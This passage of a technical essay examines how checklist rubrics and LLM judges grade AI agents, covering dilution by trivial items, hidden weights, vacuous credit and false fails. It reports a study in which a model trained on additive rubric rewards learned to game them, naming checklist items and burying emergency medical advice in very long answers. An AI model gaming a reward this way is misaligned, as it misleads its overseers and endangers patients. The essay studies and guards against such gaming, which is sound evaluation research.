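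Under the hand labels, the order of the designs reversed. Listing the answer's claims came first for all three judges, with 54 or 55 correct verdicts out of 60. The overall verdict had 52 or 53, and listing the reference's claims came last with 50 to 52. The designs differ by only a few answers, and the one person who labelled them may have known the judges' verdicts. The order reversed because the design that is best at finding missing content makes the most mistakes when that content doesn't matter. An evaluator who turns a reference answer or a model run into a checklist faces the same risk, because either may contain things the task never asked for.

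Results were similar for answers written by models. Two Claude models each answered 50 ASQA questions, and the reference-claims judge accepted only 16% to 38% of their full answers, depending on the judging model and on which model had written them. Zhang had labelled these answers as complete without checking them, so some of the rejections were probably right. Every judging model accepted more of the answers when it gave an overall verdict, though Claude Opus 4.6 still accepted only 30%.

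The experiment is close but indirect evidence about checklists. The reference-claims judge made its own list and then gave one verdict, whereas with a checklist, the judge gives a verdict on each item. The results support spelling out the requirements for the judge, but they don't show how much separate verdicts would add.

### Judging the work one piece at a time

An evaluator can also divide the agent's work and leave the requirements whole. Wang, He and colleagues (*Time to REFLECT*, 2026) tested this on research agents, which search for information over many steps and write a report. They took trajectories and reports from strong agents and inserted one fault into each, such as an invented citation or a missing piece of evidence. Two people checked every altered version. A judge scored the original and the altered version separately, and was counted as detecting the fault if it scored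 the original higher.

Four judges looked for faults in two ways. In the holistic approach, they scored a whole trajectory or report. In the fine-grained approach, they scored a single step or passage. The fine-grained approach detected more faults in all 16 comparisons, by 3 to 34 percentage points. With a rubric of several quality dimensions, GPT-5.4 detected 37.1% of the faults in agents' reasoning holistically and 55.7% step by step. For faults in reports, the figures were 38.0% and 55.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved more, from 24.1% to 55.4% on reasoning and from 32.5% to 56.9% on reports.

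Two features of the design probably make the gap look larger than it would be in practice. First, the fine-grained judge was shown the altered step or passage, whereas an evaluator of real work doesn't know where the fault is. Second, ties counted as misses. The judges gave whole-number scores on short scales, so a holistic judge could easily notice a small fault in a long report and still give both versions the same score. Some of the very low holistic results, such as 0.0% for one smaller model on reasoning faults, may be largely due to ties.

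Fine-grained judging worked better for omitted evidence and thinly covered topics. In one altered report, a one-sentence summary replaced an explanation of how a method for choosing investments combines market data with an investor's own views. A judge reading only that passage has a good chance of noticing that the explanation is thin, but a judge reading the whole of a long report could easily miss it.

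Holistic judging was better at detecting reports that drifted off topic and agents that summarised their findings without noticing what they still had to find out. A passage can look fine on its own even if it doesn't belong in the report, and so can a summary after which the search should have changed direction. The judge with the narrower view is therefore more likely to miss these faults and give false credit.

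Dividing the work into steps and judging each one can still miss a skipped step. *Time to REFLECT* rewrote steps and passages, so the fine-grained judge always had a faulty piece to look at. When the refund agent never asks for agreement, there is no such step to score. The payment step might look wrong to a judge that remembers the procedure, but the log entry and the email would each look fine. Unless the judge also has the list of requirements, judging step by step resembles Zhang's answer-claims design.

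### When the missing part fools the judge on its own

In fact-checking, a verifier sometimes accepts a compound claim because part of it is true. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a model to split text into claims and compared it with other methods, including Lu and colleagues' splitting policy. On a set of long chatbot answers, that policy produced fewer than two claims per answer on average and caught only 8% of the answers that the evidence didn't support. The new model produced about 31 claims per answer and caught 50%.

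Those numbers are weaker evidence for finer claims than they appear. The two methods used different models both to split the text and to check the claims, so claim size may not explain the whole difference. The finer method also accepted only 61% of supported answers, while the coarser method accepted 94%. Averaged over supported and unsupported answers, accuracy was 55.5% for the finer method and 50.9% for the coarser one, where chance is 50%. Most of the change came from the finer method rejecting more answers of both kinds.

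Two errors that Magomere and colleagues describe show how much depends on $f$. In the first, the system left unsplit a claim that a man named Howard Taylor attended the Royal College of Surgeons and received three high honours during his studies there. The evidence said that he was a Fellow of the college and had received three high honours. The verifier accepted the whole claim, although the human label was "not supported". Magomere and colleagues say that the system could have split the claim further, but also that the label is debatable. However, the verifier had treated being a Fellow as proof of having studied at the college, and it could have made the same mistake with the attendance claim on its own.

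In the second case the system did split the sentence, which described the footballer Mauro Icardi as a striker for Galatasaray, on loan from Paris Saint-Germain and from the Argentina national team. One of the three resulting claims was that Icardi was on loan from the national team. The verifier accepted this claim, although national teams don't lend players to clubs and the evidence mentioned no such loan. The false part was already on its own, so the error came entirely from $f$, and further splitting could not have fixed it.

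## How over-split items raise the pass ratio and hide an omission

Even when a judge correctly marks the missing agreement as unmet, the score can hide it, as the refund run's 96% on the fine checklist did. A better judge can't prevent this, because the problem comes from combining the verdicts into a score.

### How trivial items dilute an omission

Suppose a checklist has $m$ substantive items and $t$ trivial ones. An agent meets a share $p$ of the substantive items, and every agent meets all the trivial ones. The agent then meets $mp + t$ of the $m + t$ items, so

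$$\text{pass ratio} = \frac{mp + t}{m + t}$$

For the refund run, $m$ is 6 and $p$ is 5/6, so adding 18 trivial items raises the pass ratio from 5/6 to (5 + 18)/(6 + 18) = 23/24.

Trivial items also push agents' scores closer together. If two agents meet shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the substantive items, their scores differ by

$$\frac{m}{m + t}\,(p_1 - p_2)$$

A refund run that skips nothing scores 17 points higher than the run without the agreement on the six-item checklist, but only 4 points higher on the 24-item one, because one missed item is 1/6 of the first checklist and 1/24 of the second. Adding the same number of items that no agent meets would shrink the gap equally, but it would lower the scores instead of raising them.

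If the verdicts are correct, dilution never changes which of two agents scores higher on the same checklist, but it can lift an agent over a fixed pass mark. Four trivial items are enough to raise the refund run to 90%, and with 18, an agent could skip two of the six requirements and still score 92%.

Over-splitting also affects the result when a benchmark averages scores over tasks. Suppose two tasks have six requirements each. The first task's checklist has one item per requirement, and the second's adds 18 trivial items to its six. An agent that skips only one requirement in the first task averages 92% across both tasks, while an agent that skips only one in the second averages 98%. Each agent skipped one requirement, so the difference comes entirely from the checklists.

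### Granularity sets hidden weights

Splitting the requirement that the agent skipped lowers the pass ratio instead. An evaluator could replace the item on agreement with three: the agent told the customer the amount, asked the customer to agree, and waited for an answer before paying. The agent in the refund run did none of these, so the run scores 5/8, or 63%, and one omission counts as three failures.

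| Checklist | Items | Weight of the agreement | Score of the refund run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item per requirement | 6 | 17% | 5/6 = 83% |
| Agreement split into three | 8 | 38% | 5/8 = 63% |
| Identity check split into three | 8 | 13% | 7/8 = 88% |
| 18 trivial items added | 24 | 4% | 23/24 = 96% |

None of these checklists assigns weights, and each item is worth one point. But if an agent meets or misses all $n_j$ items about requirement $j$ together, that requirement has a weight of

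$$\frac{n_j}{\sum_k n_k}$$

So an evaluator who decides how finely to split each requirement also decides how much it counts, usually without meaning to.

These hidden weights tend to be larger for whatever is easy to describe. An email has a recipient, a subject line, a greeting and a language, and a checklist writer can turn each into an item. Suppose five of the 18 trivial items describe the confirmation email. A run that sends no email misses those five as well as the item for the email itself, so it scores 18/24, or 75%. The run that skips the customer's agreement misses only one item and scores 96%, because the agreement produces no document with details to check. The email therefore counts six times as much as the agreement, although the shop would probably care more about the agreement. The dilution formula doesn't cover the missing email, since it assumes that every run meets the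 trivial items.

Fixing the weight of whole categories in advance can limit hidden weights. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that build financial spreadsheets from scratch. It has 129 items in 12 categories, and between 105 and 126 of the items apply to any one task. Each category has the same weight in every task, however many of its items apply, so adding formatting items can't take weight away from another category, though it can still reduce the weight of the other formatting items.

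If more than 100 items counted equally, a single failure would lower the score by less than one percentage point. Poeltl and colleagues therefore don't rely on the weighted score alone. They fail a spreadsheet if it gives a wrong answer to any of the task's numerical questions, however well it does on the other items. They also limit how many other items it can miss. Under these rules, the best agent passed only 16% of the tasks.

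### What one essential failure costs

Aich and colleagues measure how much of its score an output can keep after failing something essential. A panel of five expert personas, simulated by a language model, votes on whether each item is essential to the task. The essential items, $C$, are those that win a majority. If $w_i$ is the weight of item $i$, with negative weights for penalties, then

$$\text{failure score retention} = \max_{i \in C}\left(1 - \frac{|w_i|}{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k - \sum_{w_k<0} w_k}\right)$$

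The denominator is the total weight, with penalties counted as positive. The formula gives the score of an output that does everything right except for one essential item, the one whose failure lowers the score least. If all weights are positive, the result is one minus the lightest essential item's share of the total weight.

If the panel called all six refund requirements essential and the 18 trivial items inessential, failure score retention would be 0.50 for the two-item checklist, 0.83 for the six-item one, and 0.96 for the 24-item one.

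For the checklist that splits the agreement into three items, the formula gives a failure score retention of 0.88, since each item has an eighth of the weight. But the run that skips the agreement fails all three items and keeps only 0.63 of the score. Failure score retention therefore measures the effect of failing one item, which may be only part of a requirement. An evaluator can correct for this by adding up the weights of items that an agent would always fail together.

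Aich and colleagues calculated the measure for 60 human-written rubrics from two benchmarks of agent work, GDPval and Terminal-Bench. The average was 0.950, which is what 20 equally weighted items would give. Trivial items can't be the main reason the average is so high, because essential items held a mean of 83.5% of the weight. A task with 20 real requirements has the same problem even if the evaluator splits it perfectly, and over-splitting makes the problem worse.

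Weighting items by hand may not fix this, because the people who wrote these rubrics often didn't put the weight where the panel thought it belonged. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that Aich and colleagues could score on this point, the items with more weight tended to be the ones the panel considered less essential. The panel was simulated, so some of these disagreements may be the panel's mistakes.

In a separate test, Aich and colleagues moved weight from essential to inessential items in 35 rubrics until the essential items' share fell from 72% to 8%. Failure score retention rose from 0.956 to 0.996, which means that the least-penalized essential failure reduced the score by only 0.4% instead of 4.4%.

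Even well-chosen weights don't fully undo dilution. If the six refund requirements each have a weight of 10 and the 18 trivial items each have a weight of 1, the refund run scores 68/78, or 87%. The score returns to 83% only if the evaluator gives the trivial items no weight.

### When a model trains on the pass ratio

A model in training has a chance to exploit hidden weights, unlike an agent that is graded only once. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied this in medical dialogue by training a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to answer patients' questions and rewarding each answer according to a checklist of roughly 20 to 30 items. Like most such training, it used an additive reward, a weighted pass ratio with deductions for any penalty items, so points from one item could make up for points lost on another.

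Before any training, the study edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. It then repeated the measurement with the same items sorted into a few groups. Each group earned its points only if the answer satisfied every item in it.

| Edit to the answer | Additive reward | Grouped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 |
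| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Add a high-risk test that the case doesn't call for | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 |

Under the additive reward, a model gains about eight times as much by naming one more item as it loses by dropping the most important advice. That loss is about as small as the change in reward from a harmless paraphrase.

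Dilution doesn't fully explain such a small loss, because one item in a list of 20 to 30 equally weighted items is worth between 3 and 5 points. Some of the original answers may have already failed the relevant item, or the judge may have kept giving credit after the advice was removed. Grouping stopped the reward for naming items, but it did not increase the penalty for dropping the key advice. One likely reason is that a group with one failed item earns nothing, so an answer that already fails the group loses no more points by leaving out the advice.

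#### Coverage rose and appropriateness fell

The study then trained the model and scored it in two ways on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training checklists. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that were never used in training. One such criterion is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

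Training on the additive reward raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In a larger model, Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. A team that looked only at coverage would have concluded that the training worked.

The trained model wrote about four times as much as before. In one case, it first advised calling the emergency services after more than 2,000 characters. It answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Some answers contained the right advice but buried it, so the fall in appropriateness isn't a count of omissions.

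#### Controls and grouped rewards

The study changed one part of the training at a time to find the cause. Each trained model's result in this table is an average over three runs.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Additive reward | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Additive reward, maximum length halved | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Additive reward, critical items weighted more | 32.0 | 25.3 |
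| Same items, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same items, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric, the study's own method | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Halving the maximum length made the answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness. These answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so length may still be part of the problem. But length probably doesn't explain the difference between the additive and grouped rewards, because the model trained on grouped items also wrote very long answers.

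The choice of judge doesn't explain the fall either. The scores in the table come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-5.6-luna, a model from another company, gave lower scores overall but ranked the models in nearly the same order. It gave the untrained model 33.7 and the model after additive training 14.4. When the judges compared pairs of answers without a checklist, both picked the untrained model's answers more often than not.

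To test whether the training data alone caused the damage, the study fine-tuned the model on example answers from the same rubric collection, without a reward. Each example was the answer with the highest rubric score out of six. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, so the data alone did not cause the damage.

Grouping the items without changing their wording raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. The lowest of the three grouped runs scored 31.9, above the highest of the three additive runs at 28.4.

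ProRubric also groups the items, but it rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group's points. It scored 36.8, only slightly better than the plain groups and 17 points below the untrained model. The groups' points still add up, so a model can gain by writing more.

The results don't show that a group has to be scored all-or-nothing. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit within each group scored 36.3, and asking the judge for one overall score on the original checklist worked as well as ProRubric. In both cases, no single item earns points by itself.

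The choice of items also matters. Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed a similar reversal to rubrics that leave out important faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added one heavily weighted item to the additive reward, covering whether the answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking. Appropriateness rose to 34.2, nearly as high as with grouping. The gain is unsurprising because the new item covers almost the same thing as the physicians' criteria, but it shows that an additive reward does less damage when the checklist covers the right things.

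The effect also varied by subject. On a different measure of appropriateness that applied to every subject, additive training lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. Grouping the items word for word recovered little of the loss in science.

#### What applies to grading agents

The arithmetic applies directly because a pass ratio adds up points in the same way, so an agent can make up for a skipped requirement by meeting easy items. The editing experiment is also relevant because it only scored fixed answers and involved no training.

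The size of the fall in appropriateness does not apply to ordinary agents. It came from 300 steps of training on the reward, in single replies to patients, where adding text is easy. An ordinary agent has no such chance to learn what the checklist rewards. The risk returns if a team repeatedly changes its agent's instructions and keeps whichever version scores highest, since that also selects for behaviour the checklist rewards. It is unknown how quickly this would do harm. In this study, choosing the best of six example answers by rubric score did no harm, though those answers may just have been good.

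The grouped results give evaluators a reason to consider judging items one at a time but scoring them in groups. They are weaker evidence that grouping would expose a skipped requirement, because leaving out the key advice lowered the model's score by almost the same amount with or without grouping.

### Credit for content that isn't there

An important item can also have the same effect as a trivial one if the judge marks it met whatever the agent did. Fan and Yoon (2026) call this vacuous credit in *MetaRubric*. It is a form of false credit in which the judge gives an item a high score even though the answer contains none of the information or action the item requires.

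In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether the schedule depends on the region. One item requires the model's reply to include a question about where the patient lives. The reply mentions only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the item as met.

Fan and Yoon measured how often this happens with a deletion test. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a particular item during training and had GPT-5.5 make two edited copies of each, one with everything the item required removed and one with general statements removed instead. Two judges then graded the copies with the prompt from training.

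| Judge | Credit kept without the required content | Credit kept without the general statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The judges gave somewhat less credit when the required content was removed, especially the newer judge, but they still gave most of it. Both judges are small models, and a stronger one would probably do better. The figures may be somewhat too high, because any edit that left some of the required content in place would make the judge look worse than it was.

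Vacuous credit adds to dilution. If items count equally and the judge wrongly credits a missing requirement with probability $f$, skipping one requirement lowers the expected score by

$$\frac{1-f}{m+t}$$

For example, at the newer judge's rate of about 0.70, the missing agreement would lower the pass ratio by 5 points on the six-item refund checklist, compared with 17 under a perfect judge. On the 24-item checklist, it would lower the ratio by 1.3 points instead of 4.

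Clearer wording can reduce $f$. Fan and Yoon give the example of changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", so that a remark about regions no longer seems to satisfy the item. Similarly, a judge is more likely to give vacuous credit for "the agent respected the customer's wishes about the amount" than for "the agent asked the customer to agree to the amount before paying", which describes an act the judge can look for.

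They also had the judge score each item on whether the answer satisfied it, whether the required content was there, and whether the evidence supported it, and used the lowest of the three scores. When they removed these checks and a related limit on unsupported claims, the trained model's results on two medical benchmarks fell by 1.2 and 2.6 points. They ran each version only once, so differences this small could be partly chance.

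### Finding items that carry little information

One way to reduce dilution is to remove items that don't help tell good work from bad. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing for this purpose. In their model, an answer has an overall quality $z$, and each item has a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$, which is how sharply the item separates better answers from worse ones. The probability that an answer meets the item is

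$$P = \Phi\big(a(z-b)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. How much the verdict is expected to reveal about quality, known as its Fisher information, is

$$I = \frac{a^2\,\phi\big(a(z-b)\big)^2}{P(1-P)}$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density. Information is highest when an answer is equally likely to meet or miss the item. With the same discrimination, an item that the answer has a 99% chance of meeting carries about a ninth as much.

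Yazdani and colleagues compared groups of answers to the same prompt, across four datasets and three models. They found that between 52.3% and 80.5% of the items, depending on the dataset and model, got the same verdict for every answer in the group. This figure includes items that every answer missed, so it doesn't show that all of them were trivial. Whether every answer passed or missed them, these items shrink the gaps between the answers' pass ratios.

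The researchers then judged items one at a time, always choosing the one expected to be most informative given the verdicts so far. They could leave 21.0% of the items unjudged while keeping a 95% correlation with the training signal from the full checklist. When they chose items at random, they could leave only 10.0% unjudged.

A model trained with the new way of combining verdicts, but with only half the items judged, scored within 0.1 points of standard training on all the items. With every item judged, the new method scored 1.2 points above standard training, so leaving out half the items removed roughly all of that advantage. Each setting had only one training run.

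Other projects keep low-value items out from the start. The experts who wrote the rubrics for *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of work in banking, law and consulting, included only what a task needs to count as complete. Each task has 1 to 10 items, 4.06 on average. If a task has four equal items, an agent that skips one loses a quarter of the score.

Short checklists bring back the problem of coarse items. Some of the banking tasks require a single figure that depends on many intermediate steps. If an agent skips a check that happens not to change the figure, the item still passes.

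*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tells the model that writes its rubrics to remove items that add almost no "discriminative value" beyond the others. It also warns against rubrics that only check whether an answer mentions something, and asks for items on how the parts of the answer work together. That advice makes sense for judging the quality of an essay, but an evaluator looking for skipped work often needs to ask simply whether the agent did something, as long as the act matters.

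Removing items because they carry little information is riskier when the aim is to catch omissions. Yazdani and colleagues' method assumes that all items reflect one underlying quality, but an agent can do excellent work and still forget to ask for the customer's agreement. How informative an item is also depends on how often agents fail it, not on how much a failure matters. If 99 out of 100 refund runs verify the customer's identity and 99 out of 100 emails have a subject line, both items could look equally uninformative from the verdicts. The evaluator can safely drop the subject line item but has to keep the identity check to catch the one run that pays a stranger.

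## How extra items fail correct work when every item must pass

The 18 trivial items in the fine refund checklist raised the score of a run that skipped the customer's agreement. When every item must pass, that run fails on the agreement alone, so the trivial items don't change its result. They can only hurt runs that skipped nothing, because each one is another chance to fail correct work.

Failing work that does what the task asks is called a false fail. If item $i$ wrongly fails correct work with probability $e_i$, and the errors are independent, correct work passes the whole checklist with probability

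$$P(\text{pass}) = (1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n)$$

If ten items each wrongly fail 5% of correct work, about 60% of correct work passes all ten ($0.95^{10}$). With a 1% error rate per item, a correct refund run passes the six-item checklist 94% of the time and the 24-item checklist 79% of the time. These figures assume that the items' errors are independent. If the ten 5% errors all fell on the same runs, 95% of correct runs would pass, and if they never overlapped, only 50% would.

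The same arithmetic applies when an evaluator splits an item with a 5% error rate into three narrower ones. If each new item keeps the 5% rate, 86% of correct work passes instead of 95%. To keep the pass rate at 95%, each new item needs an error rate of about 1.7%.

Some false fails happen because the judge misreads a fair item. The judge in *ShellBench* failed 16 of 202 items that human graders passed. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), the best judge of coding agents was right about 89% of the time, averaged over met and unmet items. Other false fails happen because an item adds a requirement that wasn't in the task. A better judge can't prevent these, and one such item can cause nearly all correct work to fail.

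### Security reports with planted flaws

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how the items themselves affect the result. They invented 12 cloud environments, each a set of accounts and settings that an organisation might run, and wrote reports like those of an AI agent checking them for security problems. Each environment had two planted problems that a report had to mention and several minor points that it could leave out. For each environment, they wrote two correct reports and four with a single flaw: a missed problem, an invented problem, a problem placed on the wrong resource or an exaggerated impact. This gave them 24 correct reports and 48 flawed ones.

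The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the environment's full inventory, one report and the checklist, and went through the whole set twice. For each checklist, Asgari and colleagues give the share of correct reports that passed and the share of flawed reports that the checklist caught.

When the judge had no checklist and only had to decide whether a report was correct, it passed every correct report and every report that had missed a problem. Claude Opus 5.5 did better but still passed 75% of the reports that had missed one.

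An author then wrote six items for each environment. The first two items caught 52.1% of the flawed reports, the first four caught 74.0%, and all six caught 100%. The share of correct reports that passed stayed at 95.8% throughout.

Claude Opus 5.5 also wrote a list of 12 items for each environment, ranked by importance. When reports had to pass only the first four items, 20.8% of correct reports passed. This fell to 2.1% with the first eight items and was 4.2% with all 12. The rise from 2.1% to 4.2% is one verdict out of 48, and it must have happened because the judge judged an earlier item differently, since adding items can't otherwise let more reports pass. The full list caught every flaw, but this is expected because it also failed almost all the correct reports.

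Changing the judge or the format made little difference. With Claude Haiku 5.5 or Opus 5.5 as the judge, at least 95.8% of correct reports still passed with the hand-written items, and at most 4.2% passed with the generated ones. All three judges are Claude models, so judges from other companies might differ more.

### What the generated items required

In one environment, a folder of payroll files was public, and logging was off for the account that held it. The correct reports mentioned both problems. The generated list also required a recommendation to make the folder private, a mention that logging was off on a second account, and a note about missing resource locks or deletion safeguards. The correct reports had none of these, so even a perfect judge would have failed them. Nearly every generated item that failed a correct report went beyond the required content.

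However, Asgari and colleagues decided for themselves what counts as required. A client could reasonably expect a security report to recommend a fix. The model that wrote the items had only the inventories and a short description of the task, and it was not told that recommendations were optional. Its low pass rate partly measures how badly it guessed an unwritten standard. An evaluator who has a model write a checklist from a brief task description runs the same risk.

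The comparison also overstates how well the hand-written items work, because their author knew which problems to look for. Asgari and colleagues later added one more real weakness to each environment and a report that omitted it. The hand-written items caught none of these 12 unforeseen omissions.

### How far the results separate content from count

Several results suggest that correct reports failed because of what the items required, not how many there were. Far fewer correct reports passed four generated items than six hand-written ones. When the model could choose any number from 4 to 10 items per environment, it wrote 7.7 on average, and only 5.6% of correct reports passed, so the requirement of exactly 12 items wasn't the cause. Longer lists also had little effect on the judge's answers. Its answer to the same item differed between a shorter and a longer list in 2.1% to 3.5% of cases,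 compared with 0% to 3.2% when it judged the same list twice.

The most direct evidence comes from having Opus revise the hand-written items for four rounds, looking for ambiguities, gaps and flaws that no item would catch. Opus did not see how people had labelled any report. Some revisions had to keep the number of items fixed, and others could only delete or merge items. The rates below are for an enlarged set of 108 reports that includes the unforeseen omissions. Of the 108 reports, 36 are correct.

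| Revision | Items per environment | Correct passed | Flawed caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 97% | 83% |
| Free, first attempt | 7.7 | 6% | 99% |
| Free, second attempt | 9.1 | 11% | 99% |
| Number of items fixed | 6.0 | 72% | 86% |
| Delete or merge only | 4.0 | 100% | 83% |

The share of correct work that passed fell by 25 points even when the number of items was fixed, so changing the content of items can do harm on its own. Revisions that were free to add items did much more harm, mostly by adding items that required security recommendations. The freedom to add items therefore matters too, because it lets a writer add more unnecessary requirements. Fixing the number of items doesn't fully prevent this, since a rewritten item can contain several new conditions.

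The experiment never added a long series of fair items that correct work plainly meets. The hand-written lists have at most six items, so they aren't evidence that 24 good items would be harmless, and by the product rule the judge's errors would eventually add up. Asgari and colleagues checked the rule on 12 versions of their checklists and found that the product of the items' pass rates within each environment was within 2 points of the observed rate. This is weak evidence that the errors are independent, because an item that fails either every correct report in an environment or none of them gives the right product either way.

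### Generic items on human-labelled text

Asgari and colleagues repeated the experiment on two human-labelled datasets. SummEdits contains summaries that are consistent or inconsistent with a conversation. RAGTruth contains answers and news summaries that are faithful to their sources or include unsupported content. Opus wrote ten general items for each dataset, again ranked by importance.

| Judging method | SummEdits: correct passed | SummEdits: flawed caught | RAGTruth: correct passed | RAGTruth: flawed caught |
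|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 91.1% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 items | 86.3% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 items | 79.5% | 80.8% | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 items | 76.7% | 83.6% | 41.2% | 95.0% |

On SummEdits, each longer list failed some additional correct summaries and caught a few more flawed ones. On RAGTruth, going from three items to ten failed another 36% of the correct responses and caught only 2.5 percentage points more of the flawed ones.

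A few of the RAGTruth items caused most of the failures of correct answers. One item prohibited any inference beyond what the source directly supports, and about half of the faithful answers to questions failed it. One answer said that Oracle had two chief executives because its founder had stepped down and two people had replaced him. The human annotators accepted this as faithful, but the judge failed it on two items because no passage explicitly gives that as the reason.

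When the judge read the same ten items as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, 75.0% of the faithful responses passed. One borderline inference no longer failed the whole answer. In both collections, an omission counts as an error only if it makes the text wrong, so these results measure false fails and provide little evidence about skipped work.

### Tests that reject correct code

The same problem occurs when software does the grading. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks in which a solution passes only if it passes every test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. In 35.5% of them, the tests enforced solution details that the task left open, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the task description never mentioned.

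One task's tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name the task description doesn't give, so a working solution that used a different name failed. Another task described one bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three. The 138 tasks were ones that models found hard, and such tasks are more likely to have bad tests. Even so, the two faults affect about 75 tasks, or 15% of the whole benchmark.

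OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. Overly strict tests are not the only fault. In 9.4% of the tasks, the main fault that human reviewers named most often was tests that an incomplete fix could pass, so a test suite can check for things the task never asked for and still miss skipped work.

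A high failure rate is a reason to suspect that an item is unfair, but doesn't prove it. In a *ShellBench* task, agents had to recommend a restaurant that suited everyone's budget, diet and schedule. Of 846 runs, 828 chose the right restaurant but only 220 passed, and 518 failed solely because they didn't name the files they had relied on. Dropping that requirement would raise the pass rate from 26% to 87%. But naming those files was part of the request, so these agents had skipped part of the task.

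To keep out unfair items, Tkachenko and colleagues tell the model that writes their rubrics to check whether a response could reach the right answer by another valid route and still fail the item. If so, it should drop the item, make it less important or reword it. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) similarly requires that good responses of quite different kinds be able to meet every item. Either rule would exclude the `get_annotation` test. Both need care when a task prescribes a procedure. For example, a refund agent that must get the customer's agreement could skip that step and still pay the right amount to the right card. A rubric writer who considers only the outcome would drop the item on agreement.

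### Why accuracy hides false fails

Evaluators often test a checklist on work in which they have planted flaws, so most of the test set is flawed. If a share $\pi$ of the set is flawed, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \times \text{flawed caught} + (1-\pi) \times \text{correct passed}$$

The generated list that averaged 7.7 items caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. When 90% of the reports are flawed, its accuracy is 89%, compared with 85% for the hand-written list. When half are flawed, its accuracy is 52%, hardly better than guessing, compared with 90% for the hand-written list.

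Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend averaging the two rates, which gives the same result whatever the share of flawed work. They also show how a poor grader blurs the difference between two agents. If the agents' true rates of correct work differ by $\Delta x$, their measured pass rates differ by

$$\Delta y = (\text{correct passed} + \text{flawed caught} - 1)\,\Delta x$$

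A true difference of 50 points would appear as about 2 points with the generated list and about 40 with the hand-written list.

Collot and colleagues prefer a single average because two separate rates can favour different judges. For a checklist meant to catch skipped work, reporting both rates is better, because the average gives missed omissions and false fails equal weight. On SummEdits, the six-item and ten-item lists both average 80%, but the ten-item list catches more flawed summaries and fails more correct ones.

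### Finding the items responsible

The two rates show that a checklist fails correct work, but not which items are responsible. Counting how often each item fails doesn't show this either, because several items may fail the same run. Asgari and colleagues divide the responsibility among the items with the Shapley value, a game theory method for sharing an outcome among the players who produced it. Each player's share is the average change in the outcome when that player is added, taken over random orders of adding the players.

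Here the players are the items. Let $F$ be the set of items that the judge marked unmet on one run. As the items arrive in random order, the verdict changes from pass to fail when the first member of $F$ arrives. Each member is equally likely to be first, so its share is

$$\phi = \frac{1}{|F|}$$

and every other item gets nothing. If the run was flawed, the share counts as credit for catching it, and if the run was correct, it counts as blame. An item has a unique catch when it alone failed a flawed run. The method needs only the judge's verdicts and a label for each run saying whether it should have passed.

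The table applies this to five invented refund runs. The checklist has items for the agreement, the log entry and the email, plus one for an apology, which the instructions didn't require. The agent apologised unless the table shows otherwise.

| Run | Should pass? | Agreement | Log | Email | Apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped the agreement | no | 1 | | | |
| Skipped the log and the email | no | | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
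| Skipped the email and the apology | no | | | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Skipped only the apology | yes | | | | 1 |
| Skipped nothing | yes | | | | |
| **Credit** | | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| **Blame** | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Unique catches** | | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agreement and the email have the same credit, but only the agreement has a unique catch. Without that item, the run that skipped the agreement would pass. Removing the apology item would let the correct run it failed pass, without letting any flawed run pass.

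Once the apology item is gone, the email item becomes the only one that catches the run with neither an email nor an apology. The evaluator therefore has to recalculate each item's unique catches after every deletion. The log item has no unique catch because none of the five runs skipped only the log. Deleting it would still be a mistake, because no other item would catch such a run.

### An open item that caught unforeseen omissions

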